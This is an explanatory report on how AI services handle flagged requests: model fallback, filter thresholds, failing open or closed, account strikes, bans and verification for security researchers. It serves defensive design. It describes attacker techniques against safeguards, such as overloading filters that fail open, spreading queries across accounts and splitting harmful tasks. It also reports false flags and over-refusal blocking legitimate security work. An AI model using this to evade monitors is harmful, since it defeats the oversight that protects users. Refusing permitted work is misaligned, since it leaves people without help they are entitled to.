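The service can also leave out part of the request. Model Armor, Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and answers, works with Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for organisations. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*, if a document violates the company's policy, the assistant leaves it out of the request. This suits indirect prompt injection because the planted text never reaches the model and the user can carry on. It helps less if the user wanted a summary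 of that document, and a false positive on one sentence can exclude the whole file.

Blocking a request before the model answers prevents any of the answer from reaching the user. Stopping mid-answer is necessary when the danger appears only in what the model writes, but it protects less the later it happens. If the model is explaining a ten-step attack, stopping after the ninth step withholds only the last one. A legitimate user loses the rest of the answer wherever the stop comes.

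### Anthropic's visible fallback

A fallback still gives the user an answer. In Anthropic's apps, the response to a flagged request on Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 depends on the policy area the classifier assigns to it. The table shows the rules as of October 2026.

| Policy area | On Opus 5 | On Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk cybersecurity | Switch to Opus 4.8 | Switch to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | No switch | Switch to Opus 5 |
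| Frontier model development | No switch | Switch to Opus 5 |
| Extraction of reasoning | Block | Block |

Frontier model development covers a small set of skills for building the most advanced language models, such as writing low-level programs for certain AI chips. Anthropic says the check shouldn't affect the vast majority of ordinary machine learning work.

Reasoning extraction means getting the model to reproduce its private reasoning in its answer. Anthropic associates this with distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Anthropic blocks these requests without offering a weaker model instead. Users can still ask "why did you do that?" Developers can trigger the block by accident, for instance by asking for a "reasoning" field in a structured answer. Anthropic advises them to ask instead for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result.

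When a request falls back, the service runs it again on the weaker model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model, Opus 4.8, has its own safeguards. If it also blocks the request, the user has to edit the message and try again.

The conversation then stays on the weaker model. The user can select the stronger one again at any time, but the flagged message is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback. Anthropic says editing the message before retrying often helps.

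Developers who use the models through Anthropic's programming interface have to turn fallback on. They can let Anthropic choose the replacement for each policy area or name up to three models for the service to try in order. If all of them decline, the developer receives the last model's refusal. For about an hour after a successful fallback, the service sends later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement. This avoids running, and sometimes charging for, an attempt that would probably fail again. Anthropic recognises the conversation by storing a code computed from its text, not the text itself. This routing isn't guaranteed, so the stronger model may still receive a later request.

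App users can switch the feature off in their settings, but the classifiers stay on. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to a weaker model. This may suit someone who would rather rewrite a question than receive a weaker answer, but probably not someone who leaves an agent working overnight, because a single flag could pause the task until morning.

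### Settings on cloud platforms

Cloud platforms leave many of these choices to the developer, and their filters use different kinds of thresholds. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes thresholds for the severity of violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes thresholds for the classifier's confidence, which Google's Model Armor also uses. Microsoft's filter would probably rate a mild insult low in severity and let it through at the default setting, but even Bedrock's weakest active filter would block it if the classifier were highly confident that it was an insult.

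| Platform | What the threshold measures | Strictest active setting | Mode that detects without blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure content filters | Severity | Low | Annotate only |
| Google Model Armor | Confidence | Low and above | Inspect only |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence | High | Detect |

On Azure, "Low" is a severity threshold, so the filter catches everything of low severity or worse. On Bedrock, "High" is the strength of the filter, which catches even content it detects with low confidence. A developer who copies a setting from one platform to the other could get the opposite of what they intended. Microsoft's overview of its newer guardrails labels Low "least restrictive", even though it defines Low as the setting that flags the most.

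Azure's detectors for attacks on the model, called Prompt Shields, return a yes or no, with no severity level. By default, the detector for jailbreaks is on and the one for indirect prompt injection is off. A developer who builds an email assistant and keeps the defaults therefore gets no check for instructions planted in the emails. Any customer can turn Prompt Shields off, but customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the violence filter or set it to annotate only.

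AWS lets developers choose whether to block prompt attacks or only detect them. Google's default depends on how a developer sets up Model Armor. Templates created in its web console block violations in Gemini Enterprise. But according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the command that turns on screening for a whole project on that platform starts in inspect-only mode, which does not stop attacks.

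Google also lets an organisation set minimum thresholds, which it calls floor settings. Developers can't create a template less strict than their project's floor. But according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a project's own settings override inherited ones and can disable them. The minimum therefore protects an organisation only if the organisation controls who can change each project's settings.

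### A defender whose request looks like an attacker's

A penetration tester who needs exploit code will benefit from a delay only if the second check has more information than the wording of the request. A fallback may give the tester working code, but a weaker model will have written it.

Anthropic still allows Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities, but scanning a binary (a finished program without its source code) can cause a fallback. The distinction makes some sense because attackers often have only the binary, but so do defenders who have to check software bought from another company.

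OpenAI advises people whose requests it blocks to focus on a defensive outcome and omit exploit details that the outcome doesn't require. A system administrator who wants to repair a flaw can do that, but a tester often can't, because the client is paying for proof that the flaw is real. Rewording a request doesn't change whether OpenAI's rules allow it, as the company notes, but it may change whether the detector blocks it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused some requests much more often than others that meant the same thing.

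Verification gives the service evidence that the request alone can't provide. Organisations that already use Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's verification programme can get Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions. The programme doesn't yet include Opus 5.5, so a verified tester may get more help from Opus 5.

### A false flag halfway through a long task

A programming agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task. If a classifier wrongly flags one call in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a task of 300 calls has a 26% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the errors probably cluster, so most tasks will have no false flags, while a task that involves security code may have several.

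In *How to turn this off?*, a forum post about a January 2026 version of the programming tool Cursor, a user complained that an output filter had repeatedly stopped the agent without giving a detailed reason. The user argued that the filter should warn people but never halt the work. This single, unverified complaint can't establish how common the problem is, but it illustrates why a refusal that might be a small nuisance in a chat is more serious for an agent, which may already have changed three of the five files it needed to change.

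Falling back to a weaker model can keep the task going, but the handover loses information. If a request is flagged while the answer is streaming, Anthropic passes the weaker model only the text written so far, without the first model's reasoning or tool requests, and the weaker model continues from there. If the answer isn't streaming, the weaker model starts it from the beginning. In the apps, a false flag at step 40 of 100 would leave the weaker model to do the remaining 60 steps unless the user noticed and switched back.

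Many agents also delegate work to smaller agents, each of which needs its own fallback setting. If a smaller agent lacks one, a flag there results in a refusal even if the main agent has a fallback. The developer may not notice, because Anthropic returns refusals as successful responses, which ordinary error monitoring ignores. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and answers from fallback models separately, and to set an alert for a gap between the two counts.

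### A fallback model that can do harm

A fallback reduces harm only if the weaker model gives an attacker much less help. When Opus 5.5 passes a dual-use biology question to Opus 5, Opus 5 applies safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, so the switch relies on Anthropic's judgment that Opus 5 is less dangerous in this field. Helton got ransomware from Opus 4.7, which is a reason for caution in cybersecurity because the current fallback model is newer than Opus 4.7.

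The earlier loss figures can show how much weaker the second model has to be. Allowing an attack causes a loss of 100 units. Blocking causes a loss of 10 if the request is legitimate and 5 if it is an attack. This example assumes that fallback causes a loss of 3 units for a legitimate user and that a second check is not an option. If the weaker model's answer to an attacker does 20 units of harm, fallback is the best response when the probability of an attack is between about 4% and 32%. At 60 units, the range shrinks to between about 7% and 11%. Above about 72 units, fallback is never the best response, and the service should either allow the request or block it.

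Providers have to repeat this estimate whenever they change the fallback model. A new flagship can turn the previous one into the fallback, as happened with Opus 5, and the "weaker" model then gets stronger with each release.

### When the detector is down

If a detector crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, the service must either let requests through unchecked (failing open) or refuse them all (failing closed).

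Google Cloud lets Gemini Enterprise customers choose whether the assistant allows or blocks requests and answers when Model Armor fails to screen them. If customers configure Model Armor through the API and don't specify a mode, the assistant blocks them all, including legitimate ones. Blocked queries don't count as breaches of Google's service guarantee.

Google Cloud's Agent Platform, where developers can call Gemini models directly, fails open. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, the platform processes the request without screening it. It also skips screening in regions where Model Armor isn't available. Azure also failed open, according to the October 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Content filtering*. If the filter was down or too slow, the request went through unfiltered, and the only sign was an error message in the response, which the developer's software had to check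 for.

Fallback also needs a rule for when the replacement model is unavailable. If that model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal and may suggest a model to try directly. It advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect.

With no detector, the best estimate of the probability that a request is an attack is the base rate, and failing closed means blocking everyone at that probability. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then under the losses used above, the average loss per request is 0.1 units for failing open and about 10 for failing closed. Failing closed would be the better choice only if a successful attack caused a loss of more than about 10,000 units, 100 times the assumed loss. Failing open is therefore reasonable for a shop's chatbot, but probably not for a model that could help someone make a biological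 weapon.

If a service skips a slow filter, attackers have a reason to overload the filter and then send the requests they want to get through. Failing closed becomes the better choice once attacks exceed about 9.5% of traffic, which could happen quickly if attackers learn that the filter is down.

Operators can also disable only the features that the missing detector protected. An email assistant that has lost its check for planted instructions could keep summarising messages but stop sending them. If a chat service has a model that is safe to run without the detector, it could temporarily move all users to that model.

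## Responses to an account over time

Account-level actions, such as warnings, restrictions, suspensions and closures, change how a service treats all of a user's later requests. They let a service act on a series of requests even when no single request is suspicious enough to justify a refusal. In its safety document for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks are easier to judge as whole operations than as separate actions.

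### How repeated flags add up

Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and that on any given day the classifier flags something from half of the attackers' accounts and 2% of the legitimate ones. Each flagged day then makes the odds that an account belongs to an attacker 25 times higher.

| Flagged days in a row | Probability that the account belongs to an attacker |
| --- | --- |
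| 1 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 99.7% |

Under the losses used earlier, one flagged day justifies a further check and four justify a suspension.

Each day without a flag roughly halves the odds that an account belongs to an attacker. An account with four flagged days in a week still has a 98% chance of belonging to one. Four flagged days in a month would suggest an innocent user, because an attacker of this kind would average fifteen. Counting flags over a limited period therefore makes sense, although an attacker who knows the period can work more slowly to keep the count low.

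### When many flags have one cause

The calculation assumes that legitimate users get flagged by chance, so one flagged day doesn't make another more likely. Suppose 1% of legitimate users are security researchers, whose ordinary work gets flagged on half of all days. Everyone else's rate is about 1.5%, which keeps the average for legitimate users at 2%. The service has a million accounts and suspends any with at least four flagged days in a week.

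| | Flags fall by chance | Researchers get flagged more often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers suspended | 500 | 500 |
| Legitimate users suspended | 5 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |

A classifier can flag the same share of legitimate accounts each day whether its mistakes are spread across many people or fall repeatedly on the same ones. When they fall on the same people, waiting for more flags won't help the service distinguish a security researcher from an attacker, because the researcher's hundredth flag has the same cause as the first. The service needs another kind of evidence, such as proof that the researcher has permission to test a system.

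PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that in April Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and got the same error each time. Other security researchers said the agent had suddenly started blocking tasks that had worked a few days earlier. If their accounts are right, only the blocking had changed. A service that treated every failed attempt as a new offence would have mistaken the repeated attempts for persistent abuse.

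A resumed conversation still contains the text that caused the first flag, so a service should count repeated flags on that text as one. It should not count flags caused by documents the user didn't write.

### AppSensor

Website developers faced this problem long before chatbots. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, designed AppSensor to detect attackers from inside an application. Coates (2008), in *OWASP AppSensor*, reasoned that attackers find many weaknesses by trial and error, so a website that detects their failed attempts may be able to stop them before one succeeds. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. The jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute developed against GPT-5.3-Codex used up to 200 tries per request, which could produce many flags.

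Coates divided events into two classes. A suspicious event might be a mistake, such as a username that ends in stray punctuation. An attack event is something a user would hardly ever do by accident, such as putting part of a database command into a web address. Three suspicious events count as one security event, and so does a single attack event. The website adds up each user's events across all its pages and drops them from the total after 24 hours. Coates suggested these sample thresholds, which each site should adapt:

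| Security events in 24 hours | Response |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | Warning message |
| 3 | Warning and logout |
| 5 | Warning and a 5-minute lockout |
| 7 | Warning and a 30-minute lockout |
| 10 | Indefinite lockout and a notice to the administrator |

A clumsy user would get a warning after six suspicious events in a day and an indefinite lockout after 30. An obvious attacker would get the warning after two attempts and the lockout after ten.

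Sites can also set rules for particular events. For example, an OWASP introduction for developers describes blocking an account after its user attempts an unauthorised action three times in five minutes. OWASP's *AppSensor ResponseActions* includes milder responses, such as lowering a user's internal trust score or reducing how much money the user can transfer before an extra check. Similarly, OpenAI refuses a wider range of security questions from higher-risk accounts on Astra.

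AppSensor's counts are harder to apply to an AI service. Coates treats the use of special tools or specialist knowledge as a sign of attack, which is reasonable on a shop's website, where customers have no need to send database commands. But people pay AI services for help with specialist work, including security work. Few events on an AI service are therefore as unambiguous as AppSensor's attack events, and operators should be more reluctant to lock anyone out after a fixed count.

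### OpenAI's sequence for API customers

Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own products do so through its API, a programming interface. For these customers, OpenAI describes the following sequence on GPT-5:

1. Classifiers sort requests by risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

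OpenAI doesn't publish how many requests count as "repeatedly". Publishing the number would help attackers stay below it, but without it, honest customers can't tell how close they are to a warning.

The waiting period gives a developer time to find and stop the user responsible, though a week may be too short. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the operator of an app with thousands of users described receiving a warning for the whole organisation. The operator hadn't been screening every input, because that would add a delay, and thought a fix might take more than 14 days.

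OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out separate rules for models with strong hacking abilities. If suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access. Customers who think this is a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. The seven days therefore seem to be the length of the suspension, whereas in the GPT-5 sequence they are the time the customer has to fix the problem.

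Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their requests and answers. For these customers, OpenAI also acts on individual requests and may return an error partway through a streamed answer, probably because it has less material to review afterwards. The thresholds for repeated activity still apply, so OpenAI must keep some count of suspicious events.

### Strikes and expert review

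For Codex, OpenAI tracks each account's risk over time with strikes, which are recorded violations that count towards later penalties. Experts review cases as they escalate. When the monitor flags a session, automated systems analyse it more closely, and people review certain high-risk cases. They consider how much harm the account's activity could do and what the user seems to intend. Depending on this assessment, OpenAI may warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

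The closer analysis is important because most of the monitor's flags in OpenAI's deliberately difficult test were wrong. If every flag became a strike, honest penetration testers would accumulate them quickly. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and says it may act on high-risk work with both defensive and offensive uses when it sees malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. How a user's requests change over time is therefore relevant, as well as their number. Someone who moves from finding a flaw to stealing passwords gives much stronger evidence of an attack than someone who keeps looking for flaws.

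OpenAI applies a similar set of penalties to accounts for the general public: a warning, a temporary suspension and permanent closure. For some violations, OpenAI first gives the user a chance to correct the problem, and may close the account if the problem continues.

A warning can also make a later flag of the same kind stronger evidence of an attack, because innocent users who understand what they did wrong will usually stop. But this works only if the warning is clear enough to act on. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described receiving a cyber abuse warning while building ordinary business software. OpenAI's reply to the developer's appeal didn't identify the prompt responsible. The developer couldn't tell what to change, so a second flag would have added little to the first.

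### Safety identifiers

A safety identifier lets OpenAI count flags separately for each of a developer's users. The developer usually creates the identifier by hashing the user's email address or username into a code that doesn't show the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session code instead.

User identifiers mainly protect the developer and its other users. Under the cybersecurity rules, OpenAI may revoke access for a whole organisation that doesn't supply them. If the organisation does supply them, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. OpenAI doesn't mention review or warnings for cutting off an organisation without identifiers. In an app with 10,000 users, a single attacker could therefore cause the other 9,999 to lose access, and might do so on purpose. OWASP warns about this danger when a response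 disables a feature for many people at once.

A combined count is also poor evidence. If 2% of the app's 10,000 users get flagged each day by chance, OpenAI will see flags from about 200 of them, even if none is an attacker. Without identifiers for individual users, those flags look like one customer who keeps breaking the rules.

The system depends on developers, who don't have to use it. Those who do must send the same code separately through each API and in each new session, or OpenAI will lose track of the user's history. A dishonest developer could also invent a new code for every request. OpenAI therefore still reserves the right to cut off an organisation after repeated violations.

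### Bans that cannot be undone

Once OpenAI has blocked a user's safety identifier, all later requests with that identifier return an error. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier."

The service can lift a mistaken suspension, or the user can wait for it to end. A mistaken permanent ban keeps doing harm, so it should require stronger evidence. With the losses used earlier, a suspension required about a 95% probability of an attack. If a permanent ban harms an innocent user ten times as much as a suspension, the threshold rises to about 99.5%, which means the odds of an attack have to be eleven times higher.

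Four flagged days in a row would pass this threshold in the first example, but would not pass it when the researchers are included. A service can rarely be sure enough about the causes of its flags to trust a figure of 99.5%, so a person should review the evidence before any permanent ban. Severe danger is a good reason to act before that review is complete, but a suspension stops the user as quickly as a ban and leaves room to correct a mistake.

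Mistakes do seem to happen. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 1,700 bans.

A developer could get around a mistaken block by giving the user a new identifier. But OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and correcting a mistake this way would look the same to OpenAI as letting an attacker back in.

### Verification and trusted access

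Identity checks and trusted-access programmes change the prior probability, which is the probability that a user is an attacker before the service considers any flags. If the 5,000 researchers and 500 attackers suspended in the second example all applied to a programme that admits 90% of researchers and 2% of attackers, it would admit 4,500 researchers and 10 attackers.

| | Researchers | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
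| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admitted | 4,500 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Not admitted | 500 | 490 | 49% |

The service can now tolerate many more flags from the people it admits, but the same flags have become stronger evidence against everyone else, including the 500 honest researchers who were not admitted.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for security work, and both divide them by risk.

| Tier | Main uses | Open to individuals |
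| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Yes |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development | By exception only |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | No |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Testing critical infrastructure | No |

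OpenAI requires an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key for individual access. The key, a small device the user needs in order to sign in, makes it harder for an attacker to take over a verified person's account. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members who don't meet the new security requirement go back to standard access and can still use ChatGPT.

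Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in its Red Team tier and requires background checks, along with controls on their accounts and devices. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

A provider can also ask for identification after an account has raised suspicion. In April, Business Today (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company's checks applied to a small number of cases of potentially fraudulent or abusive activity. An account that passes a check can still be banned later.

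### Privacy, exclusion and impostors

Verification requires honest users to hand over information that could harm them if it leaked. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID and sometimes a selfie. *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside company, Persona, stores the images, and that Anthropic can view them but doesn't keep copies. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data or share it for marketing, but it will respond to valid legal demands, which could deter a researcher who investigates government spyware.

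The programme also requires data retention by default. A penetration tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, so storing them creates a risk for the client too. Anthropic allows some organisations with an exemption to use the programme without retention, but this won't help most independent researchers.

Many honest people can't qualify. An independent penetration tester can't apply to Anthropic's Red Team tier as an individual. A small testing firm with no accreditation or other recognised credential must show, among other evidence, that it has at least two certified testers and a year of business registration. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region, and if a check fails, OpenAI says its support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some members' access because of an error in its verification process,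 then apologised and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

People who use a model through another company's product may have further difficulties. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a team developing security apps called Claude Opus 4.8 almost unusable because of repeated blocks. Anthropic referred the team to Cursor, where verification was still in development and would go to enterprise customers first, according to a reply on the forum. Anthropic now accepts applications through outside platforms for its two lower tiers.

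Tightening checks to keep out impostors also excludes more honest users. Helton got his approval from Anthropic within a few days and said the process was not "exactly robust". He compared it with banks' customer checks, which combine proof of identity with continued monitoring for unusual activity. The monitoring is essential because a passport doesn't show what someone intends to do. Anthropic has since introduced tiers with different evidence requirements, though it still aims to decide on Defense Access in two days.

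OpenAI accepts that its vetting won't stop every malicious applicant, so it still monitors members after admitting them. In the example, only ten attackers were admitted, but each can now get help that the service would refuse an ordinary user. A programme reduces total harm only if the provider keeps limits on the most dangerous requests and removes members who abuse their access.

### Banned users who return

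Coates pointed out that an attacker can create many accounts on a site that doesn't control who registers, and use each one until the site locks it. With his sample thresholds, an attacker would need 20 accounts to make 200 obvious attempts. Opening that many is easy if registration takes only an email address, but much harder if each account needs a different payment card or identity document.

OpenAI advises developers to make users register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. But such rules keep out people who have no card or don't want to identify themselves. A service could reserve them for its most dangerous features and leave basic use open. It could also limit new accounts' access until they build up a history. A returning attacker would then gain less from each new account, but honest newcomers would have to wait too.

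The service can also try to recognise the person behind the new account. Two accounts with the same payment card probably belong to the same person or household, while two on the same network, such as a university's, may belong to strangers. AppSensor's list of responses includes blocking a range of network addresses, which could shut out everyone on that network to stop one user.

Returning users make ban totals hard to interpret, because someone who opens and loses five accounts counts five times. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with a reported 690,000 in the first half of 2025. The totals include bans for violating its terms or its rules on supported countries, as well as for misusing the models.

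## What a response tells an attacker

An attacker who loses an account keeps what he learned from using it. He can learn something about how the service judged his request from any response he observes, and use that to decide what to try next, even if he doesn't know how the classifier works. Honest users also reword questions that the service has refused, so a service can't simply forbid people to try again.

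### How much each signal reveals

Information theory measures the information in a signal in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A signal with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. A score from 0 to 1 given to two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits. A refusal from Anthropic's programming interface includes the name of one of five policy areas or none, so there are seven possible outcomes counting the ordinary answer, and the response carries at most 2.8 bits.

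Real signals carry less than this, because some outcomes are much more common than others, but the maximum gives a rough ranking.

| Signal | What the attacker learns | Most it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical score | Whether a change helped, and by how much | 6.7 bits |
| Named category | Which policy area the classifier assigned | 2.8 bits |
| Change of model | That a classifier intervened, and perhaps on which subject | 2 bits on Opus 5.5 |
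| Yes or no | Whether the request passed | 1 bit |
| Delay | That a further check probably ran | Less than 1 bit |
| Suspended account | That something in a long history looked suspicious | 1 bit for the whole history |

A score is useful to an attacker because it lets him compare failed attempts. If a change lowers a request's score from 0.95 to 0.85, a service with a threshold of 0.8 still refuses it, but an attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped. Without the scores, he sees two identical refusals.

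A switch to another model can reveal which subject triggered it, even if no notice names the subject. Opus 5.5, for example, uses one replacement model for cybersecurity and another for biology, and it blocks reasoning extraction outright, which makes four possible outcomes including an ordinary answer. For developers, Anthropic's response includes the category that triggered the switch, so they don't need to infer it.

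Delay is a weaker signal because a busy server or a difficult question can also slow an answer. An attacker would have to send the same request several times to be confident of the cause.

A graduated response tells an attacker roughly what score a request received. Each action in the earlier example corresponded to a range of probabilities, so an attacker who sees which action the service took knows roughly which range the request fell into. The intermediate steps that spare legitimate users from a refusal also give attackers more information about the score.

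### Facebook's four phases

Facebook faced attackers who adapted to its filters long before AI services did. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software that checked every action on the site, about 25 billion a day, and divides the contest with attackers into four phases.

| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it | What the defender wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
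| Attack | The attack is running undetected | Attacker | To shorten it |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker | To shorten it |
| Defense | The response is working | Defender | To lengthen it |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is changing the attack | Defender | To lengthen it |

The defence phase ends when the attacker realises that the attack has stopped working, which he does immediately if he sees an error message. Facebook therefore obscured its responses. Someone suspected of phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up their passwords) could still see his own messages on the site, but nobody else could. While he kept sending them, he wasted his time and harmed nobody.

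To lengthen the last phase, Facebook relied on evidence that was hard to change. Phishers could easily reword a message, but when Facebook began to consider the network addresses that messages came from, the phishers had to route their traffic through hijacked computers and relays around the world.

Stein and colleagues also wanted to respond quickly. In one phishing attack they describe, the number of messages grew for hours before Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour. They would rather accept a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Facebook tried to stop the harm quickly but delay when the attacker found out.

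An AI service often can't do both. Unlike a phisher, who can't see his victim's inbox, someone who asks a model for exploit code sees the answer and notices at once if the code is missing. The Facebook approach suits indirect prompt injection better, because the person who planted an instruction in a web page usually can't see what the model did with it. If the service removes the instruction and completes the user's task, the attacker may never learn why his attack failed.

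### The cost of a flagged query

Researchers who study attacks on classifiers used to compare them by the total number of queries each attack needed. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this leaves out the attacker's main expense. An ordinary query costs him almost nothing, but a flagged one may cost him his account. They propose this measure:

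cost = Q × c + F × k

Q is the total number of queries, and c is the basic cost of each one. F is the number of queries that the classifier flags, and k is the additional cost of each flag. The paper estimates from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

In tests, image classifiers flagged 50% to 84% of the queries in existing attacks. Modified versions of the attacks reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some needed at least 350 times as many queries in total, which is worthwhile only if each flag is very damaging to the attacker.

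They also ran two versions of one attack against a commercial detector of sexual images. The detector didn't penalise flagged queries, so they estimated how many accounts each version would have needed on a platform with rules like Meta's, which restrict an account for a day after seven violations.

| Version | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 225 | 172 | 25 |
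| Designed to avoid flags | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The second version makes 86 more queries but produces 93 fewer flags, so an attacker would prefer it once getting a flag is about as bad as making one more ordinary query. Almost any penalty would therefore give an attacker a reason to switch. A service that starts to penalize flags should expect its remaining attackers to produce fewer of them, which makes a low count weaker evidence of innocence.

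UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that an automated search defeated deployed chatbot classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI. One attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330, and the other took 800,000 and cost $210. Both used accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, the queries might be the attacker's smallest expense. If a service flagged only a tenth of 800,000 queries and closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 800 accounts.

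### Detection across many queries

A classifier that judges each request separately can't see that a request is the three-hundredth version of the same question. A stateful defence can, because it keeps a record of earlier queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design:

1. The service converts each query into a set of features that it can compare with those of other queries.
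2. It compares the new query with the ones it has stored.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it rejects the query or bans the account.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) measures such a defence by how many times it detects an attack before the attack succeeds. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so the strength of the defence depends on how hard accounts are to obtain. In model stealing, an attacker copies a model by collecting its answers. One later defence against this could force the attacker to create as many as 65 accounts.

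Results vary widely between designs. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the 2019 detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, so an attacker with several accounts could persist. Blacklight's own method reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to as little as 0%. These experiments used image classifiers, where an attacker typically submits many nearly identical pictures. The results may not carry over to chatbots, because people can express the same request in very different words.

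Legitimate queries can be similar too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of still images from a security camera. A programming agent may also resend the whole conversation to an AI service at every step with only a few new lines. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which covers attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions from a model, warns that simply adding up similarities can flag too many ordinary conversations. Its detector, AdvGuard, first checks each query alone, then links similar queries within a session and examines the pattern of links.

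If an attacker spreads queries over many accounts, the service has to find the accounts working together. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports much weaker results when colluding accounts made up 0.5% of 10,000 than when they made up 5% of 1,000. There were 50 colluding accounts in both cases, but ten times as many accounts in total in the first. The paper also advises providers to expect about twice as many false alarms as the detector's nominal rate implies. Suppose a detector with a nominal rate of 1% finds all 50 colluders among the 10,000 accounts. At the nominal rate, it would also raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 33%. At double that rate, it would raise about 200, and precision would fall to 20%.

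An attacker can also imitate ordinary users. According to the same paper, this slows detection but doesn't prevent it, as long as some difference from normal traffic remains and the monitor can collect evidence over several weeks. Detection at that speed may be fast enough to stop someone copying a model, which takes many queries, but too slow to stop someone who needs one dangerous answer.

Some attackers produce no flags to count. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) show that splitting a harmful project into small, harmless-looking tasks can be an effective way to get help with it. They consider stateful defences a promising countermeasure, since the harm becomes visible only when someone looks at the tasks together.

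Even a monitor that reads the whole conversation can still miss an attack. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor reviewed the conversation so far after each turn. It raised an alarm in 829 of 6,000 conversations, while 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. Even if every alarm had been for a successful jailbreak, the monitor would have missed two-thirds of them.

Monitoring across queries is most promising against automated searches, because they repeat themselves and trigger many flags. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) recommends using it against these searches in addition to checking single requests.

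### Making a search slower or more expensive

**Coarser reasons.** A service can tell the user that it blocked a request without saying which rule it applied. API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* describes a gateway, a program that sits between an application and the AI models it uses. When the gateway blocks a request, it returns only the name of the filter to the caller and records the category of harm in the operator's log, so the operator can still investigate a complaint.

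Naming the category of a blocked request may not help an attacker much. Someone who asks how to make a virus more contagious already knows the subject is biology. The category is more useful to a person who can't see why a harmless request failed, such as a developer who accidentally triggered the block on reasoning extraction. Hiding the category protects the service mainly when a request touches several subjects and the attacker doesn't know which one triggered the block.

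If a service suspends an account seconds after a suspicious request, the attacker can guess which request was responsible. A random delay makes this harder. If the attacker sends 200 requests a day and the service waits a random time of up to five days, he has about 1,000 requests to consider.

The attacker also keeps the account while the service delays suspending it. Stein and colleagues point out that catching a fake account early lowers its value to the attacker, which is an argument against waiting. A delay makes sense only if the service keeps refusing his dangerous requests. Even then, the delay makes it harder for an honest user to work out what led to a mistaken suspension.

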